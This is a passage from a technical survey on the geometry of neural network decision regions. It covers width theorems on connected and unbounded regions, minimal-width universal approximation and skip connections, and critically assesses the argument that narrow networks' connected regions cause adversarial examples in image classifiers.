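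Later detectors related to this one mostly do not measure the curvature of the decision boundary. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) uses the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when its weights, rather than its input, move slightly in a given direction. The paper describes this as curvature only in a "loose sense". The detector flags an input when this quantity exceeds a threshold, and the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the network. In a test on 1,000 MNIST images, the values spread upward after an adversarial attack.

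Part of that rise could come from lower confidence. With two classes, the Fisher information in a direction v equals p(1 − p)(v·∇s)², where p is the probability of one class, s is the difference between the two logits, and the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely and about 0.001 when p is 99.9 per cent. An attack that stops near the boundary could therefore raise the Fisher information about 250-fold without changing ∇s. As with the curvature detector, a comparison with the network's confidence alone would show whether the geometry adds anything.

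Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, estimate the intrinsic dimensionality of the loss gradients, meaning the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimensionality of two. They found that the gradients' dimensionality differs consistently between natural and adversarial data, and used this difference to recognise whole batches of adversarial inputs on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, they report detection rates above 92 per cent against a range of attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, a widely used combination of several attacks.

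Testing a detector against Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack is broader than testing it against DeepFool alone, and it does not depend on the perturbation being minimal. However, the standard forms of both attacks target only the classifier. A detector that succeeds against them can recognise several kinds of adversarial example, but it may not resist an attacker who tries to deceive both the detector and the classifier.

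Estimating curvature from random directions has also been applied to detecting inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of an object that belongs to none of the network's classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses Hessian-vector products to estimate the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which gives the highest curvature in any direction, and the trace, which reflects the average curvature. It compares these values both for whole data sets and for single inputs.

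This work measures the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary, so it does not test the reversal of signs. It does raise a problem for treating unusual curvature as evidence of an attack, because an unfamiliar but unaltered photograph may also have it. Fawzi and colleagues compared adversarial images only with ordinary validation images. Testing the detector on photographs from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes as well would show how many of them it wrongly flags as attacks.

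## When a narrow network can produce only connected regions

The path experiments suggest that each class of an image network occupies one connected region. The networks may be too narrow to form disconnected regions, and Nguyen and colleagues proved in 2018 that some networks have this limit.

### The theorem

Take a feedforward network with d inputs, hidden layers of widths n₁, n₂, …, n_(L−1), and an output layer that computes one score per class. The theorem has three conditions:

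- The network is pyramidal, meaning that d ≥ n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ … ≥ n_(L−1).
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank. In a pyramidal network, this means that no unit's weights are a combination of the weights of other units in its layer.
- The activation function of every hidden layer is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value.

Under these conditions, every nonempty decision region is an open, connected subset of d-dimensional space. The theorem holds for any depth, number of classes and output-layer weights, regardless of how the network's weights were obtained. Leaky ReLU satisfies the condition on the activation, but ReLU does not. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), is strictly increasing but fails the condition because it takes only values between 0 and 1.

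### Working back from the scores to the input

The proof starts at the last hidden layer. Let V be the set of that layer's outputs for which class j has the highest score. Only a linear classifier follows this layer, so V is an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected.

The decision region of class j is the set of inputs that the hidden layers map into V. To show that it is connected, Nguyen and colleagues trace V back one layer at a time. A layer computes the weighted sums z = Wᵀx + b and then applies the activation σ to each entry. Suppose S is a connected set of outputs of this layer.

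1. Undo the activation. Since σ is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, each output comes from exactly one weighted sum, and the inverse of σ is continuous. It turns any path in S into a path in σ⁻¹(S), so σ⁻¹(S) is connected.
2. Undo the weighted sums. Since W has full rank and the layer is no wider than the one before it, every z comes from some x. The inputs that lead into S form the set W(WᵀW)⁻¹(σ⁻¹(S) − b) + N, where N contains the directions that Wᵀ sends to zero.
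3. Join any two points of this set by moving along a path in its first part and, at the same time, along a straight line in N. The set is therefore connected, and the argument can continue with the layer before.

If a layer has the same width as its input, N contains only zero, and the layer deforms the space without tearing or folding it. If the layer is narrower, moving the input in some directions doesn't change the output, so a region traced back through the layer extends infinitely in those directions. For example, a disc traced back from two dimensions to three becomes an infinitely long, possibly bent cylinder.

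The two-unit network for the "out of range" task shows where the proof fails for a wider layer. Its hidden layer maps the line of inputs onto an L shape in the plane. The set V is a half-plane, so it is connected, but it contains both ends of the L without the corner. The inputs that map into V therefore form two separate pieces.

### Activations with a limited range

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a version for networks with a single hidden layer. This version needs no condition on the range of the activation, so it covers the sigmoid and ELU. The possible outputs of a sigmoid layer fill an open box, so only the part of V inside the box matters. That part is convex because the box and V are both convex, and the rest of the proof works as before.

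This argument does not extend to deeper networks. A set traced back through a layer is still connected but may no longer be convex, so its overlap with a box can be disconnected. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for deep networks with these activations.

A small example shows that connected regions are not guaranteed with the sigmoid activation, written s here. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. The first layer computes u = s(x₁) and v = s(x₂), and the second computes p = s(10(u − v − 1)) and q = s(−10(u + v)). The score of class A is p + q, and the score of class B is always 0.25. The widths are pyramidal, and both hidden weight matrices have full rank.

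At the input (5, −5), p is about 0.47, so the label is A. At (−5, −5), q is about 0.47 and the label is also A. On the line x₁ = 0, u is 1/2, both p and q are below 0.007, and the label is always B. Any path between the two A inputs must cross this line, so the region of class A is disconnected. A similar choice of weights gives the same result for ELU.

The first layer maps the whole plane into a square, and the connection between the two pieces of A lies outside that square. The pieces would join if v could fall below about −0.3, but a sigmoid output is never negative. An activation that takes every real value has no such bound, so it can't cut off a connection in this way.

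ReLU can also disconnect a region. Nguyen and colleagues give an example using a 2-2-2-2 network, which has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two classes. Class 1 contains the inputs with x₁ < 1, x₂ < 1 and x₁ + x₂ < 1, as well as those with x₂ > 4 and x₂ > 2x₁ + 4. It contains no input with x₂ between 1 and 4, so these two parts are disconnected. All the weight matrices have full rank and the widths are pyramidal. The first ReLU layer collapses the plane onto the quarter where both coordinates are at least zero, which again creates an edge.

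### Bottlenecks and lost rank

The requirement that widths never increase is stricter than a limit on the widest layer. The abstract of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues describes a pyramidal network as one in which no layer has more units than the input has dimensions, but their 2-1-2-2 example fits this description and has a disconnected region. Its first hidden unit outputs x₁ + x₂, halved when negative, and the next two units process this number much as in the one-dimensional task. The network assigns class 1 to inputs where x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4. (The paper prints "and" instead of "or", which no input could satisfy.) A bottleneck reduces the effective input dimension, so a later layer can be wide relative to the bottleneck while no wider than the original input.

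A low-rank weight matrix creates a similar bottleneck, even when no layer is narrow. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier strip task, where blue data lie at both ends of a horizontal strip and red data lie in the middle. Their two hidden units compute σ(x₁ − 1) and σ(−x₁ − 1), where σ is leaky ReLU with slope α for negative inputs. Neither unit uses x₂, so the weight matrix has rank 1. The blue score is the sum of the two outputs, and the red score is printed in the paper as the constant −2α. With that value, the scores tie wherever x₁ is between −1 and 1, so the red score has to be slightly higher to classify the middle as red. Blue then occupies two separate half-planes.

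Nguyen and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such weights. Matrices without full rank have measure zero, so a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability 1. Early stopping and noise in the data and optimisation also tend to push weights away from an exact low-rank solution. When the researchers trained a network on the strip task, its weight matrix had full rank and its blue region was connected.

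They also apply the theorem to convolutional layers. A convolution reuses the same few weights at every position, so the entries of its matrix can't vary independently, and the measure-zero argument needs an extra step. If at least one choice of filter weights gives full rank, almost every choice does, because the condition for losing rank is a polynomial equation in those weights.

However, the rank condition doesn't limit how far from the data a region's connecting path can be, and a network can barely satisfy the condition. Suppose that in the strip example α is 0.1, the red score is −0.19, and 0.0001x₂ is added to both hidden units' weighted sums. The matrix now has full rank, so the blue region is connected. But a path between its two ends has to cross the line x₁ = 0, where the blue score exceeds the red one only if x₂ is greater than 500, while the data strip extends only half a unit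 above and below x₂ = 0.

### Connections outside the possible inputs

The pieces of a decision region may therefore connect only outside the set of possible inputs. Beise and colleagues give an example on the square where both coordinates are between −1 and 1. Their network has one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and its weight matrix is a rotation, so it has full rank. Within the square, one class occupies a triangle in the bottom left corner, where x₁ + x₂ is below −1.5, and a separate piece in the top left corner. The two pieces join only to the left of the square, where x₁ is below −1.25. Beise and colleagues note that the same construction works with leaky ReLU.

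An image network can therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still have a region whose valid images form several disconnected pieces. The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found between real images are almost straight, so they stay inside the box or very close to it. The theorem doesn't explain such short connections, even for a network it covers.

### One extra unit is enough

The limit of d units cannot be raised. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units on points in a square (d = 2), where one class had several separate parts. With two hidden units, the network learned a roughly linear separator. With three, it learned disconnected regions, and it did so more easily with more units. All the trained weight matrices had full rank.

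The strip example extends this to any input dimension d. The network uses two hidden units for x₁, as above, and one for each of the other d − 1 inputs, making d + 1 in total. The weight matrix now has full rank, and the output layer can ignore the extra units, so blue again has two separate half-spaces. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Makhoul and co-authors showed in 1989 that networks of threshold units, which output only one of two values, also need at least d + 1 units in the first layer to form disconnected regions.

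Adding layers does not make up for the missing unit. Earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues showed that the number of linear pieces a ReLU network can form grows exponentially with depth, so a deep network's boundary can have very many faces. But if a network of any depth satisfies the theorem's conditions, each class still has only one connected region.

### What narrow networks can approximate

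Universal approximation has nearly the same width threshold. Hanin and Sellke (2017) proved in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* that ReLU networks of unlimited depth can approximate every continuous, real-valued function on a d-dimensional cube if their hidden layers have d + 1 units, but not if they have only d.

Their construction for width d + 1 uses d units to carry the input unchanged from layer to layer. They first shift the input so that all its coordinates are positive, since ReLU leaves positive numbers alone. The extra unit stores a running value y. Because

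max{y, ℓ(x)} = max{y − ℓ(x), 0} + ℓ(x),

one further layer can replace y with the larger of y and any linear function ℓ(x) plus a constant. A similar identity gives the smaller of the two. Repeating these operations builds an approximation on a small ball and extends it outward a little at a time.

The construction can require very many layers. Let δ be a distance over which the function changes by no more than the permitted error, and let D be the diameter of the set of inputs. For a fixed input dimension d, the upper bound on the depth is proportional to (D/δ)^(d+1). For a 784-pixel digit with D/δ = 10, this power is 10^785. The construction shows that narrow, deep networks can represent such functions, but it doesn't show that anyone could train them to do so.

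The failure at width d comes from functions with a region of low values surrounded by higher ones. Beise and colleagues use a function that equals −1 at the centre of a cube and 1 on its surface. If a network approximated it to within 1/2 everywhere, the set where the network's output is negative would include the centre but not touch the surface. They prove that no network of width d can produce such a set.

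### Regions that extend to infinity

In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) extended the limit to a broad family of activation functions that includes ReLU and the sigmoid. He proved that, for at least two input dimensions, a network with hidden layers no wider than the input cannot approximate any function that has a level set with a bounded component. A level set is the set of inputs where a function takes a given value. A decision boundary is a level set, so the network cannot approximate a function whose decision boundary has a circle as one of its components.

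The proof first assumes one-to-one activations and invertible weight matrices, so the hidden layers map the whole input space, without folding it, onto an open set in a space of the same dimension. A level set of the output corresponds to the part of a flat surface inside this open set. If a nonempty level set were bounded, that part would be both compact and open within the flat surface, which is impossible. Johnson then shows that if the level sets of a sequence of functions have only unbounded components, so do the level sets of its limit. This extends the proof to ReLU and to weight matrices without full rank.

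Johnson's family contains the uniformly continuous activations that one-to-one functions can approximate uniformly. A continuous one-to-one function on the real line is always increasing or always decreasing, so every activation in the family is monotonic. *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (2024) similarly shows that Lipschitz functions, whose slopes are bounded, are limits of bijections exactly when they are monotonic.

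The connectedness theorem does not extend to Johnson's whole family, as the 2-2-2-2 ReLU example of Nguyen and colleagues shows. Johnson suggested that a similar limiting argument could probably extend it, but a sequence of networks can have connected regions while the limit does not, because the connection can move off to infinity. If the coefficient 0.0001 in the strip example shrinks towards zero, the lowest crossing point rises from 500 without bound, and at zero the region is in two pieces. Each piece still extends to infinity, which is why a result about unboundedness still holds in the limit.

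Beise and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decision regions. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected component of every decision region is unbounded. This holds for ReLU and for continuous, strictly monotonic activations. The width condition includes the output layer, so the number of classes cannot exceed the input dimension d. This limit is necessary because a linear classifier with four classes in the plane can give one class a triangular region, which is bounded. Image networks satisfy the limit because they have far fewer classes than input dimensions.

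Unboundedness is a weaker condition than connectedness. A region can consist of many pieces, as long as each extends to infinity and therefore reaches the surface of any box that contains part of it. A narrow network still cannot surround a class. Beise and colleagues tested this on pairs of concentric spheres in d = 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, using networks with 1, 2 or 10 layers of width d or d + 1. They trained each combination 100 times. Only networks of width d + 1 ever classified every test point correctly. In 8 and 20 dimensions, some combinations with that width never did, although it is large enough in principle.

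Beise and colleagues saw no effect of this limit when they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a collection of handwritten letters. Networks with widths far below the input dimension could fit every training image. A finite set of images rarely surrounds another class in all 784 pixel dimensions, so a region that extends to infinity can still fit the data. Beise and colleagues suggest that the relevant threshold might instead be the intrinsic dimension of the data, but leave this open.

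### Classes linked like two rings

Narrow networks can also fail when each class is in one piece and neither surrounds the other. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study two rings in three-dimensional space, interlocked like links in a chain, with one class on each ring. They prove that no network of width 3 with continuous monotonic activations can classify both rings perfectly, whatever its depth.

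The proof uses the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another, with signs for direction. It is 1 or −1 for the two rings and 0 for any two curves on opposite sides of a plane. The output layer can separate the classes only with a plane, so the hidden layers would have to change the linking number to zero. An invertible weight matrix can change only the number's sign. A monotonic activation preserves the linking number unless it merges points from different classes, because every point can move in a straight line from its old position to its new one without the rings meeting. A weight matrix without full rank flattens the space and makes linked rings intersect, and no later layer can then separate them.

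The result has a version for every dimension d, with linked classes whose dimensions add up to d − 1. In the plane, the classes are a point and a circle around it, which is the enclosure problem that Johnson and Beise et al. studied. Unlike the connectedness theorem, the result covers ReLU.

Ren and Lim trained width-3 networks on slightly thickened rings, with 30 random starts for each depth. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8 per cent accuracy. Networks with GELU, an activation that dips slightly before it rises, reached 100 per cent in their best runs at depths from 5 to 12. The ReLU networks' average accuracy fell from 84.3 per cent with 3 layers to 50.3 per cent with 20. This fall must come largely from training difficulties, since extra layers could pass the data on unchanged.

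Ren and Lim's evidence on real images is weaker. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with no layer larger than the 3,072 input values. On deer against dogs, a pair they classified as linked, the best accuracy was 90.8 per cent with non-monotonic activations and 89.6 per cent with monotonic ones. On frogs against ships, which they classified as unlinked, the gap was 0.1 percentage points. They detected the links only after projecting the images from 3,072 dimensions to 3. Two loops can always be pulled apart in 3,072 dimensions, so a link in the projection need not exist among the original images. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and make no claim about linking in the full pixel space.

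### Skip connections

Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Networks built this way, called residual networks or ResNets, escape the limits on narrow networks because of the identity

|x| = x + 2 max{−x, 0}.

The skip connection supplies the x and a single ReLU unit supplies the rest, so a layer with one unit can fold the line, which a plain layer with one monotonic unit cannot do. In effect, the skip connection adds width. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* points out that an ordinary feedforward network can imitate a skip connection by using extra units to pass the earlier values along.

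Hanin and Sellke note that hidden layers with a single ReLU unit are enough for universal approximation if every layer can also receive the original input and connect directly to the output. The network can then compute the units of one very wide hidden layer one at a time. In Ren and Lim's experiments, the best width-3 ResNet at every depth from 3 to 8 classified the linked rings perfectly. Skip connections helped less consistently in five dimensions. With ten linked pairs of spheres, the best ReLU network with skip connections was 85.4 per cent accurate, compared with 87.9 per cent for the best without them.

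A skip connection does not guarantee this flexibility. In *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026) study layers of the form εh + δf(h), where h is the layer's input, f is its trainable part, and ε and δ scale the skip connection and f. They ask whether the network's output can have a critical point, where its gradient with respect to the input is zero. Without a critical point, a smooth function cannot have a peak or a valley, so it cannot surround one class with another.

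With one input and ε = δ = 1, a layer computes x + f(x), and its slope is 1 + f′(x). The slope is always positive if f′ stays between −1 and 1, and always negative if f′ stays below −1, so the layer is monotonic in both cases. It can switch between increasing and decreasing only if f′ equals −1 at some input. Kuehn and colleagues prove more generally that, with smooth, strictly monotonic activations, a ResNet no wider than its input has no critical points if δ/ε is small enough or large enough. The network resembles a continuous flow when this ratio is small and a plain network when it is large. The exact limits depend on how steep f is.

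Without critical points, the boundary between two classes cannot close inside the region that contains the data. When one class surrounds another, the trained network typically leaves a narrow "tunnel" from the inner class to the edge of that region. Kuehn and colleagues trained ResNets of width 2 on a disc of one class surrounded by the other. The tunnel usually did not appear with standard starting weights, but it did when the starting weights were closer to zero. So whether a narrow ResNet can separate such classes in practice depends on its weights as well as its architecture.

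### The image networks in the experiments

The networks used in the path experiments do not satisfy the conditions of the connectedness theorem. A convolutional layer's width here is the total number of values it outputs, which Ren and Lim calculate by multiplying the number of channels by the height and width of each channel. The first layer of ResNet-50 outputs 64 channels of 112 by 112 values, or 802,816 values, while its input has 150,528. The table gives the same calculation for other networks in the experiments, based on their standard designs. For ViT-B/16, it uses the first layer with an activation function, which outputs 3,072 values for each of 197 image patches and markers.

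| Network | Input values | Values in the layer | Activation | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 154,587 | 290,400 | ReLU | No |
| GoogLeNet | 150,528 | 802,816 | ReLU | No |
| VGG-19 | 150,528 | 3,211,264 | ReLU | No |
| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 802,816 | ReLU | Yes |
| ViT-B/16 | 150,528 | 605,184 | GELU | Yes |

Every network in the table has a layer with about 2 to 21 times as many values as its input. None uses an activation that the theorem allows, since ReLU is not strictly increasing and GELU is not monotonic. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 also have skip connections, and most of these networks contain operations such as max-pooling or attention that do not act on each value separately. The results on unbounded regions also require every layer to be no wider than the input, so they do not apply either.

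The theorem therefore cannot explain why the regions of these networks appear to be connected, because it does not rule out disconnected ones. If the regions are connected, the cause must be training, the data or some general effect of high dimension, such as the percolation that Vrabel and colleagues propose. The theorem does apply to the networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained on handwritten digits to study adversarial examples. Those networks had one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, no wider than the 784 input pixels.

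## Whether a connected region must contain adversarial examples

Nguyen and colleagues argue that when a narrow network has to join the separate pieces of a class, an attacker can exploit the connection between them. They conclude that a network has to be expressive enough to model the true boundaries.

### The argument in five steps

For a class A, the argument runs as follows.

1. The true region of A, where the Bayes-optimal classifier outputs A, is in separate pieces.
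2. The network's region for A is connected and reaches at least two of these pieces.
3. So there is a path from one piece to another along which the network always outputs A, and this path leaves the true region.
4. So the network misclassifies some inputs.
5. So adversarial examples exist.

Step 3 follows from the first two, because two pieces joined by a path inside the true region would be a single piece. Step 4 also follows if the inputs outside the true region of A have some other true class. Where inputs never occur, no class is more probable than another, so outputting A there is not an error. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow for the opening section's strip task, because a path can pass above the strip without meeting any data.

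Step 5 does not follow from step 4. A misclassified point on the path is an adversarial example only if it belongs to another class, B, and lies close to a correctly classified natural input of B. The first four steps do not limit how far the path is from such inputs.

Step 3 holds in a stronger form. The network's confidence in A is 1/(1 + Σ exp(f_k − f_A)), where the sum runs over the other classes k. Each score f_k is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant, so the sum is convex in those outputs. The outputs that give a confidence above a given level therefore form a convex set, and the proof of the width theorem applies to the set of inputs that produce them. If the network is more than 99 per cent confident in A at a point in each piece, some path between those points keeps the confidence above 99 per cent. But that path may also be far from every natural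 input of B.

### A strip, a disc and a channel

Three arrangements of two classes in the plane show when step 5 holds. The classifiers in them are constructions, not trained networks.

All five steps of the argument hold in the first arrangement, where the natural inputs of B fill the strip between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, for every value of x₂, and those of A lie on both sides. Any path from left to right within A's decision region crosses the line x₁ = 0, where the network outputs A for an input of B. If the network classifies other inputs in the strip correctly, its boundary runs through the strip, and natural inputs of B next to that boundary have adversarial examples.

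Such adversarial examples can still be extremely rare. Suppose x₂ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network errs only in the part of the strip where x₂ is above 5. About one in 3.5 million natural inputs of B lies there, and only about one in 300,000 lies above 4.5, where a change of 0.5 is enough to reach the errors. But in the normally trained ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues tested, a small perturbation changed the label of every image. Proving that some adversarial example exists does not explain why nearly every image has one.

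In the second arrangement, the natural inputs of B fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and those of A lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). A classifier that outputs A everywhere outside radius 2 has a connected region for A, since a path can go round the disc through points such as (0, 3). The first three steps hold, but no natural input has an adversarial example closer than 1. No classifier could guarantee a larger margin, because the gap between the classes is 2.

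A narrow network cannot reproduce this classifier, because the region for B is a bounded disc, and Beise and colleagues proved that every region of a network no wider than its input extends to infinity. The third arrangement keeps the same natural inputs but makes the region for B a channel with an open top, defined by |x₁| < 2 and x₂ > −2. The region for A is still connected, because a path can pass below the channel. The points of A are 1 away from the channel's sides, and the disc of B's natural inputs is 1 away from its sides and floor, so the margins are again at least 1.

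Two hidden units are enough for something very similar. Let σ be leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, let the score of A be

σ(x₁ − 0.1x₂) + σ(−x₁ − 0.1x₂),

and let the score of B be 1.8. At (3, 0) the first score is 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, so the label is A, and at the origin it is 0, so the label is B. The region for B is a channel with its floor at x₂ = −9, and it widens slowly towards the top. The margins are at least 0.98. The weight matrix has full rank, so this network meets every condition of the width theorem, and its margins are almost as large as any classifier could guarantee.

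The two pieces of A join only below x₂ = −9 in this network, but deeper networks of width 2 can approximate the original channel, with its floor at −2. *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) shows that leaky ReLU networks with d units per layer can approximate a broad class of maps of d-dimensional space, each followed by a linear output, as closely as desired on a bounded closed set. The class contains every smooth map that has a smooth inverse and does not mirror the space.

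The map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ − g(x₁)) qualifies for any smooth function g, because adding g(x₁) back to the second coordinate undoes it. The second coordinate of the output is positive exactly where x₂ > g(x₁). If g is about −2 between the walls and rises very steeply near |x₁| = 2, this region is nearly the channel, and the margins can be as close to 1 as desired.

The proof treats the map as a gradual flow of points and divides the flow into small steps. Each step moves one coordinate by an amount that depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, and a few leaky ReLU layers can approximate each step. Li and colleagues do not bound the number of layers. They have since withdrawn their original formula for the minimum width of a universal approximator but kept the result about these maps.

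### When errors do imply adversarial examples

On some data, if a classifier has an appreciable error rate, most natural inputs are close to a misclassified one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* for an artificial task whose two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Their bound applies to every classifier and relates its error rate to the average distance from a natural input to the nearest misclassified one.

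The cause is how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The misclassified points are farthest from the rest when they form a single round cap, and even then half of the sphere lies within about 0.10 of the cap. If the classifier misclassifies one input in a million, the distance is still only about 0.21.

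A narrow network cannot surround the inner sphere, so its region for that class has to break through the outer one. Step 5 is then approximately true, because the break contains natural inputs of the other class. However, this task does not fit step 1, since each class is a single connected sphere. The errors occur because regions must extend to infinity. But in the disc and channel examples the error rate is zero, so a bound of this kind is vacuous.

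### Paths between rotated digits

Nguyen and colleagues tested their argument on a data set made from one MNIST image of the digit 1. The "red" class contains copies rotated by −5 to 5 degrees, and the "blue" class contains copies rotated by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. Each class has 2,000 training images. Only the angle varies, so the task is the "out of range" problem from the opening section in a 784-dimensional pixel space, and the true blue region has two pieces.

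They trained a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units, the largest width the theorem allows. It made no errors on the training images and its weight matrices had full rank, so its blue region must be connected. They then constructed a path in three steps.

1. Take a source image from one blue piece and a target image from the other.
2. Take a red image and change it slightly, with a single gradient step towards the blue class, so that the network labels it blue.
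3. Draw a straight line from the source to this adversarial image and another from there to the target, and check the labels at closely spaced points, with each line divided into 10,000 parts.

The network classified every image on the path as blue with high confidence. Many of these images look like members of the red class, and Nguyen and colleagues regard them as adversarial examples.

The experiment shows that this network has adversarial examples and that at least one of them is connected to both blue pieces. It does not show that the connection causes the vulnerability, because the path goes through an adversarial image the researchers had already made. The theorem guarantees some path between the blue pieces, but not one that passes close to a red image. Nguyen and colleagues write that the network has to establish its connection "around the other red class", which is compatible with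 a path that stays far from the red images.

They report no results for a wider network as a control. A network with 785 or more hidden units can form two separate blue regions, so one could train such networks on the same images and measure the margins of the red images. If forced connection causes the vulnerability, these margins should grow once the network can separate the blue regions. A clear jump between 784 and 785 units would be strong evidence, because one extra unit hardly changes the network otherwise. If wider networks are just as easy to attack, the connection is probably incidental.

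The existing evidence points towards the second outcome. Fawzi and colleagues found the same kind of path from ordinary photographs to adversarial images in CaffeNet, a network that the width theorem does not cover.

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden leaky ReLU units on all ten MNIST digits until it made no training errors. They joined two different-looking images of the digit 5 by a path through an adversarial image of a 4, and the network labelled the whole path 5 with high confidence. Step 1 is also in doubt here. Two different-looking 5s can belong to the same piece of the true region, because a writer could gradually bend the strokes of one into the other with a recognisable 5 at every stage.

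### Low-dimensional data in a large space

The rotated digits form a curve in 784 dimensions. A curve cannot separate a space of three or more dimensions, just as a wire stretched across a room does not divide the room. In general, data of dimension k can separate a d-dimensional space only if k is at least d − 1. Here k = 1 for the red images and d = 784, so a path between the blue pieces can always go around the red images.

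Such a path can even avoid passing close to the red curve. Suppose a classifier outputs red within a distance r of the red curve and blue everywhere else. If r is half the gap between the classes, both classes have the largest margins that any classifier could guarantee them. The blue region is still connected as long as the tube around the red curve is thin enough not to close up on itself. A network with 784 units cannot produce this bounded tube, but the channel example suggests that a tube open at one end might work nearly as well.

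The obvious intermediate images between the blue pieces do not look red. Blending a 1 that leans left with one that leans right gives a faint cross, which is quite different from an upright 1.

The same extra dimensions leave much room for errors near the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), treats the natural inputs of each class as a manifold, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. A k-dimensional manifold in a d-dimensional input space has codimension d − k, the number of independent directions that lead away from it. A classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong just beside it. To be robust to changes of length up to ε, it has to be right throughout the tube of radius ε around the manifold, which has all d dimensions.

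One experiment tested the effect of codimension on robustness, using two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 that lie in a plane within a higher-dimensional space. The best possible margin is 1 however many dimensions the space has. Networks were trained on 1,000 points from each circle and attacked with two gradient methods. Their average robustness over 20 training runs fell steadily as the codimension grew.

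They also found that nearly all the perturbations from the simpler attack were nearly perpendicular to the circles, which they take as evidence for the role of codimension. However, in a high-dimensional space a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to any given curve. The table compares their figures with the share expected for random directions, which follows from the geometry of the sphere.

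| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

The alignment is strong in codimensions 1 and 10, but in codimension 500 the perturbations point slightly more along the circles than random directions do. The fall in robustness is therefore better evidence for the codimension argument than the angles are. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites similar evidence from Stutz and colleagues. They found in 2019 that adversarial examples leave the manifold, and they described those that stay on it as ordinary generalisation errors.

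A second data set shows more clearly that a network can be vulnerable without lacking expressivity, even when each class is in one piece. The classes are two parallel flat squares a distance of 2 apart. A flat boundary halfway between them gives every input a margin of at least 1, and even a linear classifier can produce it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially on this task, with perturbations of length up to 1, and still easily found adversarial perturbations shorter than that. As the codimension grew, they found shorter and shorter ones.

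Their explanation is that adversarial training controls the network only in balls around the training points. For a flat two-dimensional class sampled on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it, their bound on the share of the tube inside the balls simplifies to π/d, or about 0.6 per cent for d = 502. More training data helped, but networks trained on 6,498 points were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

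A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. On the parallel squares it was perfectly robust at every codimension tested. To see why, let m be the best possible margin, so that different classes are at least 2m apart, and suppose every natural input has a training example of its class within a distance δ. An input within ε of its class is at most ε + δ from a training example of that class and at least 2m − ε from every other class. The classifier therefore labels it correctly whenever δ is less than 2(m − ε), a condition that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

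High codimension thus allows a classifier to be accurate on the data and wrong on points near it, but does not force this. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not a general solution either. On MNIST, an attack designed for them fooled them, although some of the altered digits had begun to look like the class the classifier assigned them.

### Adding a background class

Nguyen and colleagues anticipate the objection that digits do not fill the space of images. They reply that the network must label every possible image. They argue that adding a background class for images that are not digits would make it even more important that the network can form disconnected regions.

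This reply repairs step 4. If every image between two pieces of class A belongs to the background class, a path through those images consists of errors, as in the strip example. But in these errors the network mistakes an image that is not a digit for a digit, and that image may be nowhere near a 4 or any other real digit. Whether it is an adversarial example depends on which images count as natural inputs of the background class. If every image that is not a digit counts, the path runs among natural inputs and step 5 holds. If only photographs of other objects count, the path may be far from all of them.

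The reply also works only if every point on the path is a possible image. A network could satisfy the width theorem and still classify every possible background image correctly if the pieces join only outside the range of valid pixel values, as in the two-unit example of Beise and colleagues.

The requirement that regions extend to infinity applies even to a digit class that forms a single piece. A narrow network cannot enclose a region, so it cannot represent a background class that completely surrounds each digit class. A digit's region can, however, extend to infinity through inputs that no camera or scanner could produce. An MNIST digit has many pixels at exactly zero, the lowest possible value, so it already lies on the surface of the box of possible images, and its region can leave the box immediately.

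### What favours the argument

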